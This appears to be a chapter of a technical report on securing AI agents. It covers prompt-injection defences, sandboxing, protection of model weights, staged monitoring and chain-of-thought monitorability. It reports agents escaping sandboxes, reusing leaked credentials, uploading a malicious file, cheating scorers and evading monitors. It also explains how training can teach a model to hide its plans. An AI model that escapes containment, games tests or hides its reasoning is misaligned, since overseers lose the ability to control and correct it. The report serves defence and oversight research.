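Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work, running CaMeL inside each agent. They switched off its policy checks, so their results measure only the protection from separating the plan from the data. Across five models, average attack success fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 (from 36.1% to 0.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 24.6% to 0.4%). For GPT-5.5 the rate was zero even without CaMeL, so this test can't show whether CaMeL makes that model safer. The attacks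 did not adapt to the defence, and the researchers warn that the zero result does not prove GPT-5.5 would withstand stronger ones. All the attacks that still worked against CaMeL did so by passing from one agent to another.

### What the defences cost in completed tasks

On AgentDojo, an agent can often work out all its steps from the user's request, and only 6 of the 97 tasks require it to change its plan. For *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 shopping, programming and everyday tasks that all require a change of plan. Each task also requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction it finds along the way, such as a request to log in before paying. Besides CaMeL and Progent, they tested DRIFT, which starts from a plan but uses a model to judge departures from it. The table shows their results alongside those of Shi and colleagues and of Peters-Gill and colleagues,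 who measured the downsides of CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks.

| Benchmark and model | Defence | Attack success without and with it | Tasks completed without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Progent | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| ASB, GPT-4o | Progent | 70.3% → 3.9% | About the same |
| AgentDojo with several agents, five models | CaMeL, no policy checks | 12.9% → 0.2% | Lower |
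| AssetOpsBench, five models | CaMeL, no policy checks | Not measured | 21.6 points lower |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | CaMeL | 37.8% → 0% | 53.3% → 0% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | Progent | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 6.7% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | DRIFT | 37.8% → 0.8% | 53.3% → 30.0% |
| AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Progent | 20.6% → 1.6% | 51.7% → 25.0% |

CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Its attack success rate of zero is therefore weak evidence of security, since an agent that was switched off would also score zero. Progent lost most of its usefulness because the model writing its policies made small errors in assigning permissions among more than 30 tools. Over a long task, these errors added up until the monitor blocked almost everything the agent needed. The tool filter had not reduced usefulness on AgentDojo, but with it GPT-4o completed only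 8.3% of the AgentDyn tasks, because the filter removed tools that became necessary later.

AgentDyn is a harsh test. A cautious system would normally ask the user for confirmation when something unexpected happens, but the researchers told the agents not to. Three of the researchers also helped design DRIFT, which completed more tasks than the other system-level defences. Most real workloads probably fall between AgentDojo and AgentDyn. If a share *q* of a company's tasks requires a new plan midway, and an agent with a fixed plan completes none of those tasks and a share *c* of the rest, it completes *c*(1 − *q*) of the total. With *c* at 70%, the agent completes 66% of tasks if 6 in 97 require a new plan, as in AgentDojo, but 35% if half do.

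CaMeL may reduce task completion less with better models. On AssetOpsBench, it lowered completion by 13.4 percentage points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, compared with 21.6 points for all five models. A stronger planning model can write a program with branches for more of the situations that might arise, but it still can't plan for a step that is described only on a web page.

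Policy checks reduce task completion further. Garby and colleagues report that turning them on halved CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The figures from Peters-Gill and colleagues leave out this loss because they don't cover the checks, which control where data may go. Garby and colleagues also built an agent that always enforces its labels. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its checks, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. Much of the loss may therefore come from how CaMeL applies its policies rather than from information-flow control itself, though these results cover only one kind of work.

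The protection seems to hold up better against persistent attackers than defences that try to recognize planted text. Ma and colleagues tested five defences that had stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent, this time letting an attacking model revise its text after each failure. The attacking model regained some success against every defence except Progent, and its success rate against one classifier rose from zero to 28.0%. Shi and colleagues also tried attacks written to make Progent widen its own policy, which raised the success rate only slightly.

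These defences are worth using for routine work with known steps, such as paying regular suppliers. A company that installs them today for open-ended work has to either accept many unfinished tasks or approve so many exceptions that the protection weakens.

### Harm that passes every check

An agent can do damage using only the permissions its task requires. Two of AgentDojo's attacks try to make an AI travel agent recommend a hotel other than the one that best suits the user. The agent needs permission to compare and recommend hotels, so no rule about tool calls can block the bad recommendation without also blocking good ones. Shi and colleagues left these two attacks out of their tests because they fall outside Progent's scope. They also exclude attacks on what the agent tells its user, since an agent can give a false summary of a contract without making a forbidden call.

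A monitor also cannot correct a bad policy, such as one with a limit of 48,000 euros typed in place of 4,800. Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes writing them by hand as error-prone. The same paper warns that planted text in a tool's output may cause Progent's update mechanism to loosen the rules. The approver is supposed to catch this but can also make mistakes.

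Attackers can also use false data that contains no instruction, as with the forged invoice. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), such attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent and 25.0% against CaMeL without its policy checks. CaMeL keeps outside data from changing the plan, but the plan still uses values extracted from that data. Policy checks can help if those values keep their "untrusted" label. The researchers found that CaMeL's software dropped the label from some values that the quarantined model had extracted, so those values passed the checks as if they were trusted.

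Even with working labels, the company would have to decide how to handle an invoice whose amount comes from an email. A rule against paying untrusted amounts would block all genuine invoices along with the false ones. If the company instead treats all amounts up to 4,800 euros as trusted, a supplier who delivered parts worth 3,900 can bill for 4,800 and get paid. To catch this, the monitor would need a delivery record that the supplier can't alter, as it would for the parts that never arrived.

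## Isolating an agent from networks and shared systems

The payment agent may write and run scripts, for example to reconcile a year of invoices. These scripts can open files or contact servers without making a tool call, and so bypass the reference monitor. A sandbox still limits which files, networks and programs they can reach. It contains the scripts, command line or browser that carry out the model's requests, while the model itself usually runs on other machines.

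### Building a sandbox layer by layer

Engineers build a sandbox from several layers, and each one depends on an assumption that can turn out to be false.

| Layer | What it stops | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process, container or virtual machine | Scripts that read or change other programs on the computer | The software that keeps programs apart has no flaw the agent can exploit |
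| Restricted file access | Reading or changing files outside a working folder | No other program runs or trusts what the agent leaves there |
| No network access by default | Contact with any address missing from a list | The listed services don't pass data on to others |
| Credentials outside the sandbox | Theft of passwords and keys | The program that holds them limits how the agent can use them |
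| Temporary storage | Planted notes and altered software that would last into the next task | Nothing harmful leaves with the results |

An operating system gives each running program, or process, its own region of memory, and the process must request almost everything else from the kernel, the system's core. A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the computer. It shares the kernel with the rest of the machine, so a kernel flaw can let a process escape. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. A program that takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* advises designers to treat the model as a possible attacker of the trusted computing base. Every interface the agent can reach then has to withstand hostile requests, as a kernel has to withstand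 hostile programs.

The payment agent needs to read the invoice files and write one spreadsheet. If it can also write files elsewhere, it may be able to run programs, because other software on the computer executes the commands in certain settings files. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, written by the chip maker's security testers, therefore recommends that the operating system block the agent from writing anywhere except a folder from which nothing can run.

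With network access denied by default, the agent can contact only the addresses on a list. In interim advice published on 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also suggests "service-aware" proxies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. A proxy relays traffic between the sandbox and the network. A service-aware one examines the request as well as the address, so it could let the agent download from a code library but not upload to it. Address lookups, the queries that convert a website's name into a numerical address, need the same controls. In the Claude Code leak, the secret keys left the computer inside a lookup.

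A proxy can also keep credentials out of the sandbox. If the scripts need data from the accounting system, the proxy adds the necessary key after the request has left the sandbox. The agent can't reveal the key, but it can still use the key's permissions through any request the proxy forwards, so a key that opens the whole accounting system remains dangerous. NVIDIA recommends short-lived keys with narrow permissions, which the operator revokes as soon as the task ends.

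With temporary storage, the operator creates a new sandbox for each task and destroys it afterwards. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary US guidance on training and testing highly capable agents, recommends single-use infrastructure where possible. But the company has to keep the spreadsheet after the sandbox is destroyed, and it can contain formulas that run when the clerk opens it. The company could export only plain numbers and text, though a wrong number would still get through.

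### Indirect access through a permitted service

Suppose the scripts need online software packages. The company blocks the sandbox's direct internet connection and provides an internal service that downloads packages on request.

```
Agent -------- blocked -------> Internet
  |                                ^
  |                                |
  +------> Package service --------+
```

Blocking the direct link leaves a path in two steps, from the agent to the package service and from there to the internet. The same result appears if the company writes the open links as a matrix *M*, with a 1 wherever one component can send requests to another. With the components in the order agent, package service, internet:

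*M* = [0 1 0; 0 0 1; 0 0 0] and *M*² = [0 0 1; 0 0 0; 0 0 0].

Each entry of *M*² counts the two-step paths between a pair of components. The agent-to-internet entry is 0 in *M* but 1 in *M*². In a larger system, an engineer can start with the agent, add every component it can contact, then every component those can contact, and continue until the list stops growing. If the internet is on the final list, the sandbox has an indirect connection to it.

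If the package service works as designed, the agent can use the path only to fetch packages. If the agent exploits a flaw in the service and takes it over, the agent can send whatever the service's machine has permission to send. The engineer therefore has to draw the graph again, assuming the agent controls every service it can reach.

A service that stores data can connect agents even if the service has no network access. If two sandboxes can read from and write to the same package store, each agent can leave files for the other. In 2026, agents used OpenAI's package service to exchange messages and to reach the internet. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to limit communication between agents to intended channels, which requires someone to look for unintended channels.

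The company could close both routes by having staff give each sandbox an offline, read-only copy of approved packages. The agent would then have to stop whenever it needed a package that staff hadn't included. This would rarely matter for an agent that reconciles invoices, but a programming agent might need a new package every hour.

Each additional service also makes it more likely that the agent can escape. If each service independently has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that would let the agent out, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with two services and 40% with ten.

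*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), an analysis of incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, concludes that engineers should apply containment to the whole system, so that nothing crosses the boundary unless an independent mechanism allows it. This should hold even when a configuration error has opened a route or several runs are exchanging information. The team that maintains a package service therefore has to know that a sandbox depends on it.

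The same reasoning supports the NCSC's advice to separate the agent's execution environment from the supporting infrastructure and from the machines that run the model. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox should not land on a machine that also stores the monitor's policy or the model's weights. The US agencies also want operators to confirm that the list of permitted addresses and the other containment layers work before restarting agents after an incident, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

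### Four failures NVIDIA's testers kept finding

Many companies have not built even the basic layers. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, assessed agents over six months, from simple programming tools to assistants that run all the time. When the testers exploited an agent, they usually found the same four failures.

The most common problem was a lack of control over who could use the agent. Several agents held one person's credentials but answered anyone with access to the company's internal network, so anyone on that network could use that person's permissions just by asking. NVIDIA advises companies to restrict each agent to named users and match its permissions to those of the person giving the instruction.

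Many agents also had a tool that could run any command. Some developers had tried to secure it with a list of acceptable commands or a second model that reviewed each command. Neither gave much protection, because ordinary programming commands, such as those that run tests or install packages, can execute whatever code an attacker has supplied. NVIDIA recommends leaving out command-line tools wherever possible, and otherwise running them in isolation with a short list of permitted commands.

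The third failure was unrestricted outgoing network access, which let the testers connect directly to the machine where the agent ran. Where a company had restricted the network properly, the testers had to do everything by persuading the agent, which was slower and less reliable. The fourth failure was that many companies had left passwords and keys readable inside the sandbox. Network restrictions did not protect these, because the testers could often get the agent to reveal them in its chat replies, which leave the sandbox through a channel that no list of network addresses covers.

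NVIDIA sells hardware and software for AI, and it makes OpenShell, one of the sandboxes it suggests. It also suggests Docker, another company's product, and most of its advice requires neither. The account doesn't include the number of agents tested or the number with each fault, so readers can't use it to judge how common these failures are across the industry. It is better evidence of what helped, since the same testers found some agents noticeably harder to attack than others. In their experience, warnings in the standing instructions and models that judge other models regularly failed, and NVIDIA wants controls outside the model to be the first line of defence.

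### What governments and scientists recommend

Canada's national AI safety institute has since issued similar containment guidance, which organizations can adapt to their own level of risk, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment*. Researchers at the university and the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, developed the guidance. *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines* (Kervin, 2026) describes the recommendations as ways to restrict what agents can access and limit the damage if something goes wrong.

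In October 2026, an international group of scientists, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for strong sandboxing of models capable of cyberattacks, according to Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn*. The short-term measures they want include air-gapping, which means disconnecting the computers from the internet. By then, Meta had also disclosed that its models had hacked one outside company during tests, and Google had disclosed that its models had hacked three.

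An air gap suits a test in which everything the agent needs can be loaded beforehand. It removes both the direct path to the internet and the path through the package service, provided that the disconnected machines have no link to others that are online. But it makes the test less realistic, and AISI gave its agents internet access for the sake of realism. An air gap also doesn't suit most agents in commercial use, because they need to reach other systems. An agent that pays suppliers, for example, has to reach the payment system.

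### Keeping the weights from being copied or altered

A sandbox protects other systems from the agent, but developers also have to protect the model from thieves, saboteurs and possibly the agent itself. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its scaffold, monitor or permissions, and the developer can't recall the copy. Someone who alters the weights can change how the model behaves in every product that uses it. NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to pay particular attention to ways agents could copy weights or run a model unmonitored. The experts that Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked research on AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure fifth for cost-effectiveness.

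One simple protection is to cap how much data can leave the machines that hold a model's weights, which makes the weights slow to steal because the files are very large. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up 1,000 gigabytes, so copying them at one gigabyte a day would take 1,000 days. A thief who could compress the file to a quarter of its size and use ten connections, each with its own one-gigabyte cap, would need 25 days, so the cap has to apply to all connections combined. A service that sends out millions of answers a day needs a higher cap, which gives less protection.

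Encryption protects a model's weights on a disk or in transit. But to run the model, an ordinary processor has to decrypt them into memory, where an administrator or an intruder with control of the machine might read them. Confidential computing protects them there with an enclave, a region of memory that the hardware keeps encrypted and inaccessible to all other software, including the operating system.

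The developer still has to know that a remote machine has such an enclave and is running the right program in it. Hardware attestation provides evidence of this in four steps.

1. The developer's key server sends the machine a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old reply.
2. The chip computes a hash of the program in the enclave. This is a short code that would be different if anyone had changed the program.
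3. The chip signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that only a genuine chip has.
4. The key server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the hash against a list of approved programs. If both match, it sends the key that decrypts the weights.

| Measure | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Other software on the machine can't read the weights while the model runs | Flaws in the approved program or the chip |
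| Hardware attestation | A genuine chip loaded exactly this program | Whether the program is secure, and whether someone has taken it over since it started |
| Signed hash of the weights | Nobody has changed the file since the developer signed it | Whether the weights were sound when the developer signed them |

None of these measures confines an agent. The attestation is still valid if the approved program gives the model an open internet connection. An enclave can also make supervision harder because it hides the program's memory from the people who run the machine, so the developer has to build logging into the approved program.

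The measures are at different stages of development. Software companies have signed files for decades, and cloud providers already rent out ordinary processors and AI chips with confidential computing and attestation. However, security researchers have extracted secrets from several generations of enclaves, sometimes with physical access to the machine, and an attacker with a stolen signing key can fake the attestation.

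Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing for AI fourth in importance and a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth. Confidential computing would apply existing technology to model weights, code and data. The module is further from use because it requires designing and building specialized hardware that resists theft and misuse of the weights.

### Whether a capable model can escape any container

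The main objection to isolation is that a sufficiently capable model will find a flaw in any container. Kernels and hypervisors are large programs, and people keep finding vulnerabilities in them after decades of use. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a service that was supposed to isolate them. NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", and the NCSC warns of sandbox escape.

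Repeated attempts do not make escape certain, however. Let *f* be the chance that the container has a flaw the model could exploit, and *d* the chance that a single run finds it if it exists. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape in *n* runs is

*f*(1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*).

As *n* grows, this approaches *f* rather than 100%, because no number of attempts can find a flaw that isn't there.

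| Runs | *f* = 10%, *d* = 1% | *f* = 10%, *d* = 10% | *f* = 1%, *d* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 6.5% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% |

With tens of thousands of runs, as at OpenAI, *d* hardly matters and the outcome depends almost entirely on *f*. The objection then amounts to claiming that *f* is close to 100% for any container if the model is capable enough. A stronger model does raise *f*, because it can exploit flaws that a weaker one could not, but *f* also depends on the container's design.

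Defenders can lower *f* by making the trusted parts small. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends minimal, single-purpose components. If the payment agent only has to pass on an invoice number and an amount, the relay can accept two fixed-length numbers and discard everything else. An engineer can read the whole program in an afternoon and might be able to prove properties of it. A general package service must handle many file formats and request types, which gives an agent far more to attack.

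Operators can also tighten restrictions as models improve, from open internet access to a list of permitted sites, then to an offline copy, and finally to no connection. Each step removes software that the agent could attack, without anyone having to find the flaws in it first. The objection is strongest against containers that leave many services within the agent's reach, which are also the most useful containers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices mature, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*.

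Another defence is to limit the damage an escaped agent can do. The NCSC counts every key and open session an agent holds as part of its potential "blast radius". An agent that escapes with a key for drafting payments can do less than one with an administrator's password, and backups can restore the files it changes. But nobody can make leaked contracts or copied weights secret again. The agent's original permissions also don't set an upper limit on the damage, because an escaped agent may find new credentials, as OpenAI's agents did when they used ones that Hugging Face users had exposed online.

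The incidents of 2026 don't settle the argument. In *Canada watching OpenAI’s Australia hack ‘closely,’ officials say*, University of Toronto professor Ebrahim Bagheri told Global News that an environment with an internet connection was never a sandbox. His definition is stricter than the usual one, but he is right that agents that left through a connected service or an open connection didn't escape a closed container. Their success doesn't show that such agents could get out if the only route were a small relay or a person who reads their answers.

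Supporters of containment also have gaps in their evidence. *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (2026) proposes six constraints that together require independent checks before and after every action. It supports them with arguments about classes of attack and leaves prototypes and tests against attackers to future work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also argues from past attacks and established principles rather than from measured escape rates. A useful test would put successive models in the same strict container and give each a strong reason to leave. Even if one model failed to escape in every run, the next might exploit a flaw it had missed.

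## Watching a running agent and stopping it

Permissions and sandboxes set limits on an agent before it starts work. An agent can still do harm within those limits, such as paying for parts that never arrived, and the permissions and sandboxes may have flaws that nobody has found. Operators therefore also watch agents while they run, so they can stop one before it does damage or the damage spreads.

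### What a monitor can observe

A monitor is a program, often another AI model, that reads signals from a running agent and raises an alarm when they look suspicious. The table shows what each signal could reveal about the payment agent.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Planted instructions in an email | A filter is cheap, a second model is not | Harm that begins with the agent itself |
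| Outputs | Confidential prices in a reply | About the same as for inputs | Harm done through tools before the agent replies |
| Single actions | A transfer to an unknown account | One check per tool call, and a delay if the agent has to wait | Harm spread over several ordinary-looking steps |
| Sequences of actions | Copying a contract, renaming it and attaching it to an email | Storing and rereading long records | Harm completed before a pattern appears |
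| Chain of thought | A written plan to get around a refusal | A model has to read a great deal of text | Reasoning the agent doesn't write down |
| Internal activations | Patterns that resemble known attacks | Very little computing, but many labelled examples | Kinds of harm missing from the examples |

A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't read all six, because it has no access to the model's activations. Some developers also show customers only a summary of the chain of thought.

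Harm is easiest to prevent at the level of single actions, because the scaffold can hold a tool call until it has been checked. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tested this on some of the runs involved. In these preliminary experiments, the model that reviews risky tool calls in OpenAI's products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. This is encouraging, but a test on known attacks doesn't measure how often the reviewer would interrupt legitimate work.

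Checking actions one by one misses harm that comes from their combination. Casper and Mindermann cite OpenAI's argument that an incident can result from the order of an agent's tool calls without any single failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a problem with a model built for long tasks, which failed during limited internal use in ways that pre-deployment tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of whole action sequences before restoring limited use.

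Long-running agents also change as they accumulate notes and outside information. Under Casper and Mindermann's "runtime assurance" principle, operators keep checking that an agent still has the properties they approved. They want this monitoring to be independent of the agent, since an agent that has changed may misreport its own condition.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On average it raises 9.5 real alarms (0.95 × 10) and about 10,000 false ones (0.01 × 999,990), so only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. If a person needs two minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes more than 330 hours.

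This is the base-rate problem. Let *b* be the share of actions that are harmful, *t* the share of harmful actions the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless actions it flags. The share of alarms that are real is

*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When the base rate *b* is tiny, a higher catch rate *t* barely improves the chance that an alarm is real. Raising *t* from 95% to 100% improves that chance only from one in 1,050 to one in 1,000, while cutting the false alarm rate *f* from 1% to 0.01% improves it to about one in 12.

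A single monitor with so few false alarms may be impossible to build or too expensive to run on every action. Developers instead run a cheap check on every action and pass only the flagged ones to a more expensive check. The table shows three stages with the same error rates as before, assuming their errors are independent.

| Stage | Actions checked | Harmful actions flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
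|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000,000 | 9.5 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| Second | 10,009 | 9.0 | 100 | 1 in 12 |
| Third | 109 | 8.6 | 1 | 9 in 10 |

The expected number of missed harmful actions rises from 0.5 to 1.4, because every stage lets some through. The independence assumption is also optimistic, because a harmless but unusual action, such as a first payment to a new foreign supplier, may look suspicious at every stage. If the second stage repeated 30% of the first stage's false alarms, 3,000 would remain and only about one alarm in 330 would be real. Stages that examine different evidence are less likely to repeat each other's mistakes.

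OpenAI described its staged monitoring system in October 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Small classifiers first read the model's activations, and they are tuned to raise too many alarms so that they miss fewer real problems. An AI reviewer then reads the recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent examines the full record and can run code in an isolated environment to test the evidence. People review what remains. For training runs of the most advanced models and for staff use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the system starts with the AI reviewer.

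OpenAI also forwards a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers don't flag. A single harmful action that the classifiers missed would usually not be in the sample. But if an agent took 100 such actions, each with an independent 5% chance of selection, the probability that the sample included at least one would be 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. OpenAI can also use the sample to estimate how much the classifiers miss.

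In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. The figure varied widely between kinds of work.

### Activation monitors in use

To produce each token, a model computes lists of numbers, called activations, through many layers. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input and outputs a score. The model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation, whereas running a second model of similar size to monitor the agent could double the total.

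*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now uses in Gemini. The researchers ran harmful and harmless prompts through the model, saved the activations from a middle layer, and trained the probe to tell the two groups apart. When choosing the score above which the probe raises an alarm, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack, because attacks are rare.

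Long prompts caused the most trouble. A simple probe averages its score over every token, so a short harmful request hidden among libraries of code barely changes the average. A probe that uses only its highest-scoring tokens detects the request, but a few tokens in a harmless prompt of 900,000 are likely to score high by chance. One probe of this kind detected every long attack but also wrongly flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The researchers settled on a compromise that averages the score over stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

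| Test | Simple averaging probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms on long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
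| Attacks disguised in a story missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The chosen probe was nearly as accurate overall as the language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two, using the probe's result in clear cases and sending uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and made slightly fewer errors, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

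These results make probes suitable for initial screening but too error-prone to make the final decision. A false-alarm rate of 0.7% means 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary prompts, and the probe missed more than two in five of the disguised attacks. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. They also studied only users' requests. OpenAI uses probes to detect misbehaviour by the agent itself, but its August account gives no error rates for them.

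### Written reasoning as evidence

An agent's chain of thought can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why this works. The first is that models tend to reason in writing even when they don't need to. The second is that they have to do so on hard tasks, because a standard model has a fixed number of layers to process each token, so a long chain of dependent steps must pass through the written text. The second reason is a firmer basis for monitoring, since training can remove the tendency more easily than the need.

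OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of the agents in the Hugging Face incident was "highly explicit" about attempts to deceive the automatic scorer. When staff reviewed the reasoning from earlier training runs, they found that cheating had increased as training went on.

A chain of thought is not guaranteed to show how a model reached a decision. The model does part of its reasoning in its activations, and it can write down harmless steps while leaving out the one that matters. Choosing the wrong account for a payment may take no written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the worst harms would require long planning, but they consider this an open question.

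An incriminating passage in an agent's reasoning is strong evidence of a problem, but clean reasoning is weaker evidence of safety. Suppose 1% of runs involve misbehaviour, and honest agents never write anything incriminating. If misbehaving agents reveal their intent 80% of the time, clean reasoning lowers the chance of misbehaviour from 1% to about 0.2%. If they reveal it 20% of the time, clean reasoning only lowers the chance to about 0.8%.

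*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having another model score an agent's written reasoning for legibility (how readable it is) and coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning it contains). A monitor needs both because a readable explanation can omit the decisive step.

Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of its plans. Training usually rewards a model for its final result and ignores the reasoning. Suppose cheating on a task earns *r* points and honest work earns fewer. The developer adds a monitor that reads the reasoning and deducts *c* points whenever it finds a plan to cheat. Cheating openly now earns *r* − *c*, but cheating without writing about it still earns *r*, the highest score available. Training strengthens whatever scores best, so the model may learn to hide the plan instead of giving it up. The monitor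 would then report fewer problems even though the cheating continued.

Korbak and colleagues describe less direct versions of the same pressure. Rewarding a model for pleasant-looking answers can also change its reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Using a monitor to find and repair faulty training tasks can, over many training runs, favour cheating that the monitor misses. OpenAI faces this dilemma because it used chain-of-thought reviews to study the cheating it now wants to train away. Leaving faulty tasks in place would be worse, but developers have good reason to keep a monitor's verdicts out of the reward. Korbak and colleagues allow exceptions, because supervising the reasoning directly might improve a model's alignment enough to justify some loss of monitorability.

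OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model evaded OpenAI's monitors in some adversarial tests. OpenAI stresses that the model was told to evade monitoring in most of these tests, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. But Astra's system card, as quoted in the blog post *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decline in OpenAI's standard monitorability tests.

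The decline makes some encouraging results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra could have misbehaved half as often, but if the flags relied partly on written reasoning, some of the drop could also come from its reasoning showing less of what it did. OpenAI treats alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer, and it wants auditing methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

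A model's architecture also affects how much it has to write. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about Astra's use of looped Transformers. These models can pass activations through the same layers several times before writing a token, so they can do more reasoning without writing it down. The experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other developers might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, urged Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard. Both men had co-written the paper by Korbak and colleagues, in which they asked developers to consider monitorability when choosing an architecture.

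Other researchers design protocols for supervising models that may deliberately resist control.

### Whether the alarm comes in time

The delay between a harmful action and a stop has four parts: the wait until the next check, the time to raise an alert, the time staff take to decide, and the time the system takes to stop.

Under OpenAI's targets for training runs and internal Codex use, an agent could keep running for up to about 90 minutes. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, and it allows 30 minutes to alert staff and another 30 to rule out a false alarm.

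Detection was faster in recent cases, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In September 2026, a model in training used a faulty address-lookup setting to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident through its new system. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox. This is weaker evidence than the September case because the people who improved the system already knew what had happened in July.

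Thirty minutes can also be too long. On 11 July, OpenAI's agents uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face and were sharing working credentials with one another 29 minutes later, so an alert raised 30 minutes after the upload would have come too late. The agents had left many earlier signs, so a slow monitor could still have stopped that attack, but it would have no such chance against an attack with no visible preparation.

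An agent can make a payment with hardly any preparation. If it transferred 4,800 euros every ten seconds, it would move almost 2.6 million euros in 90 minutes. If the payment system accepted only one order every 20 minutes, the agent could make five transfers in that time, worth 24,000 euros. A limit on speed gives staff time to respond, and it works even if the monitor detects nothing unusual in the individual payments.

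It is safest to check actions that are hard to undo before the agent executes them. OpenAI writes that safeguards have to "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". Even a two-second check on each of 1,000 tool calls adds 33 minutes to a task, so a company might hold every transfer until the monitor has checked it but let the agent read invoices without waiting and have the monitor check those steps afterward.

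### Ways to intervene

An operator can stop a single action or the whole agent, and each kind of intervention leaves something behind.

| Intervention | What it does to the payment agent | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Rejects one transfer and lets the agent continue | The agent may look for another way |
| Pause | Stops sending input to the model and keeps its place in the task | Scripts already running and orders already sent |
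| Revoke credentials | Makes the payment system refuse further requests | Data the agent has copied, and open sessions that the system doesn't recheck |
| Roll back | Restores earlier records or reverses a transfer | Emails people have read, and money the recipient has withdrawn |
| Shut down | Ends the model's run, its scripts and its sandbox | Half-finished work in other systems |

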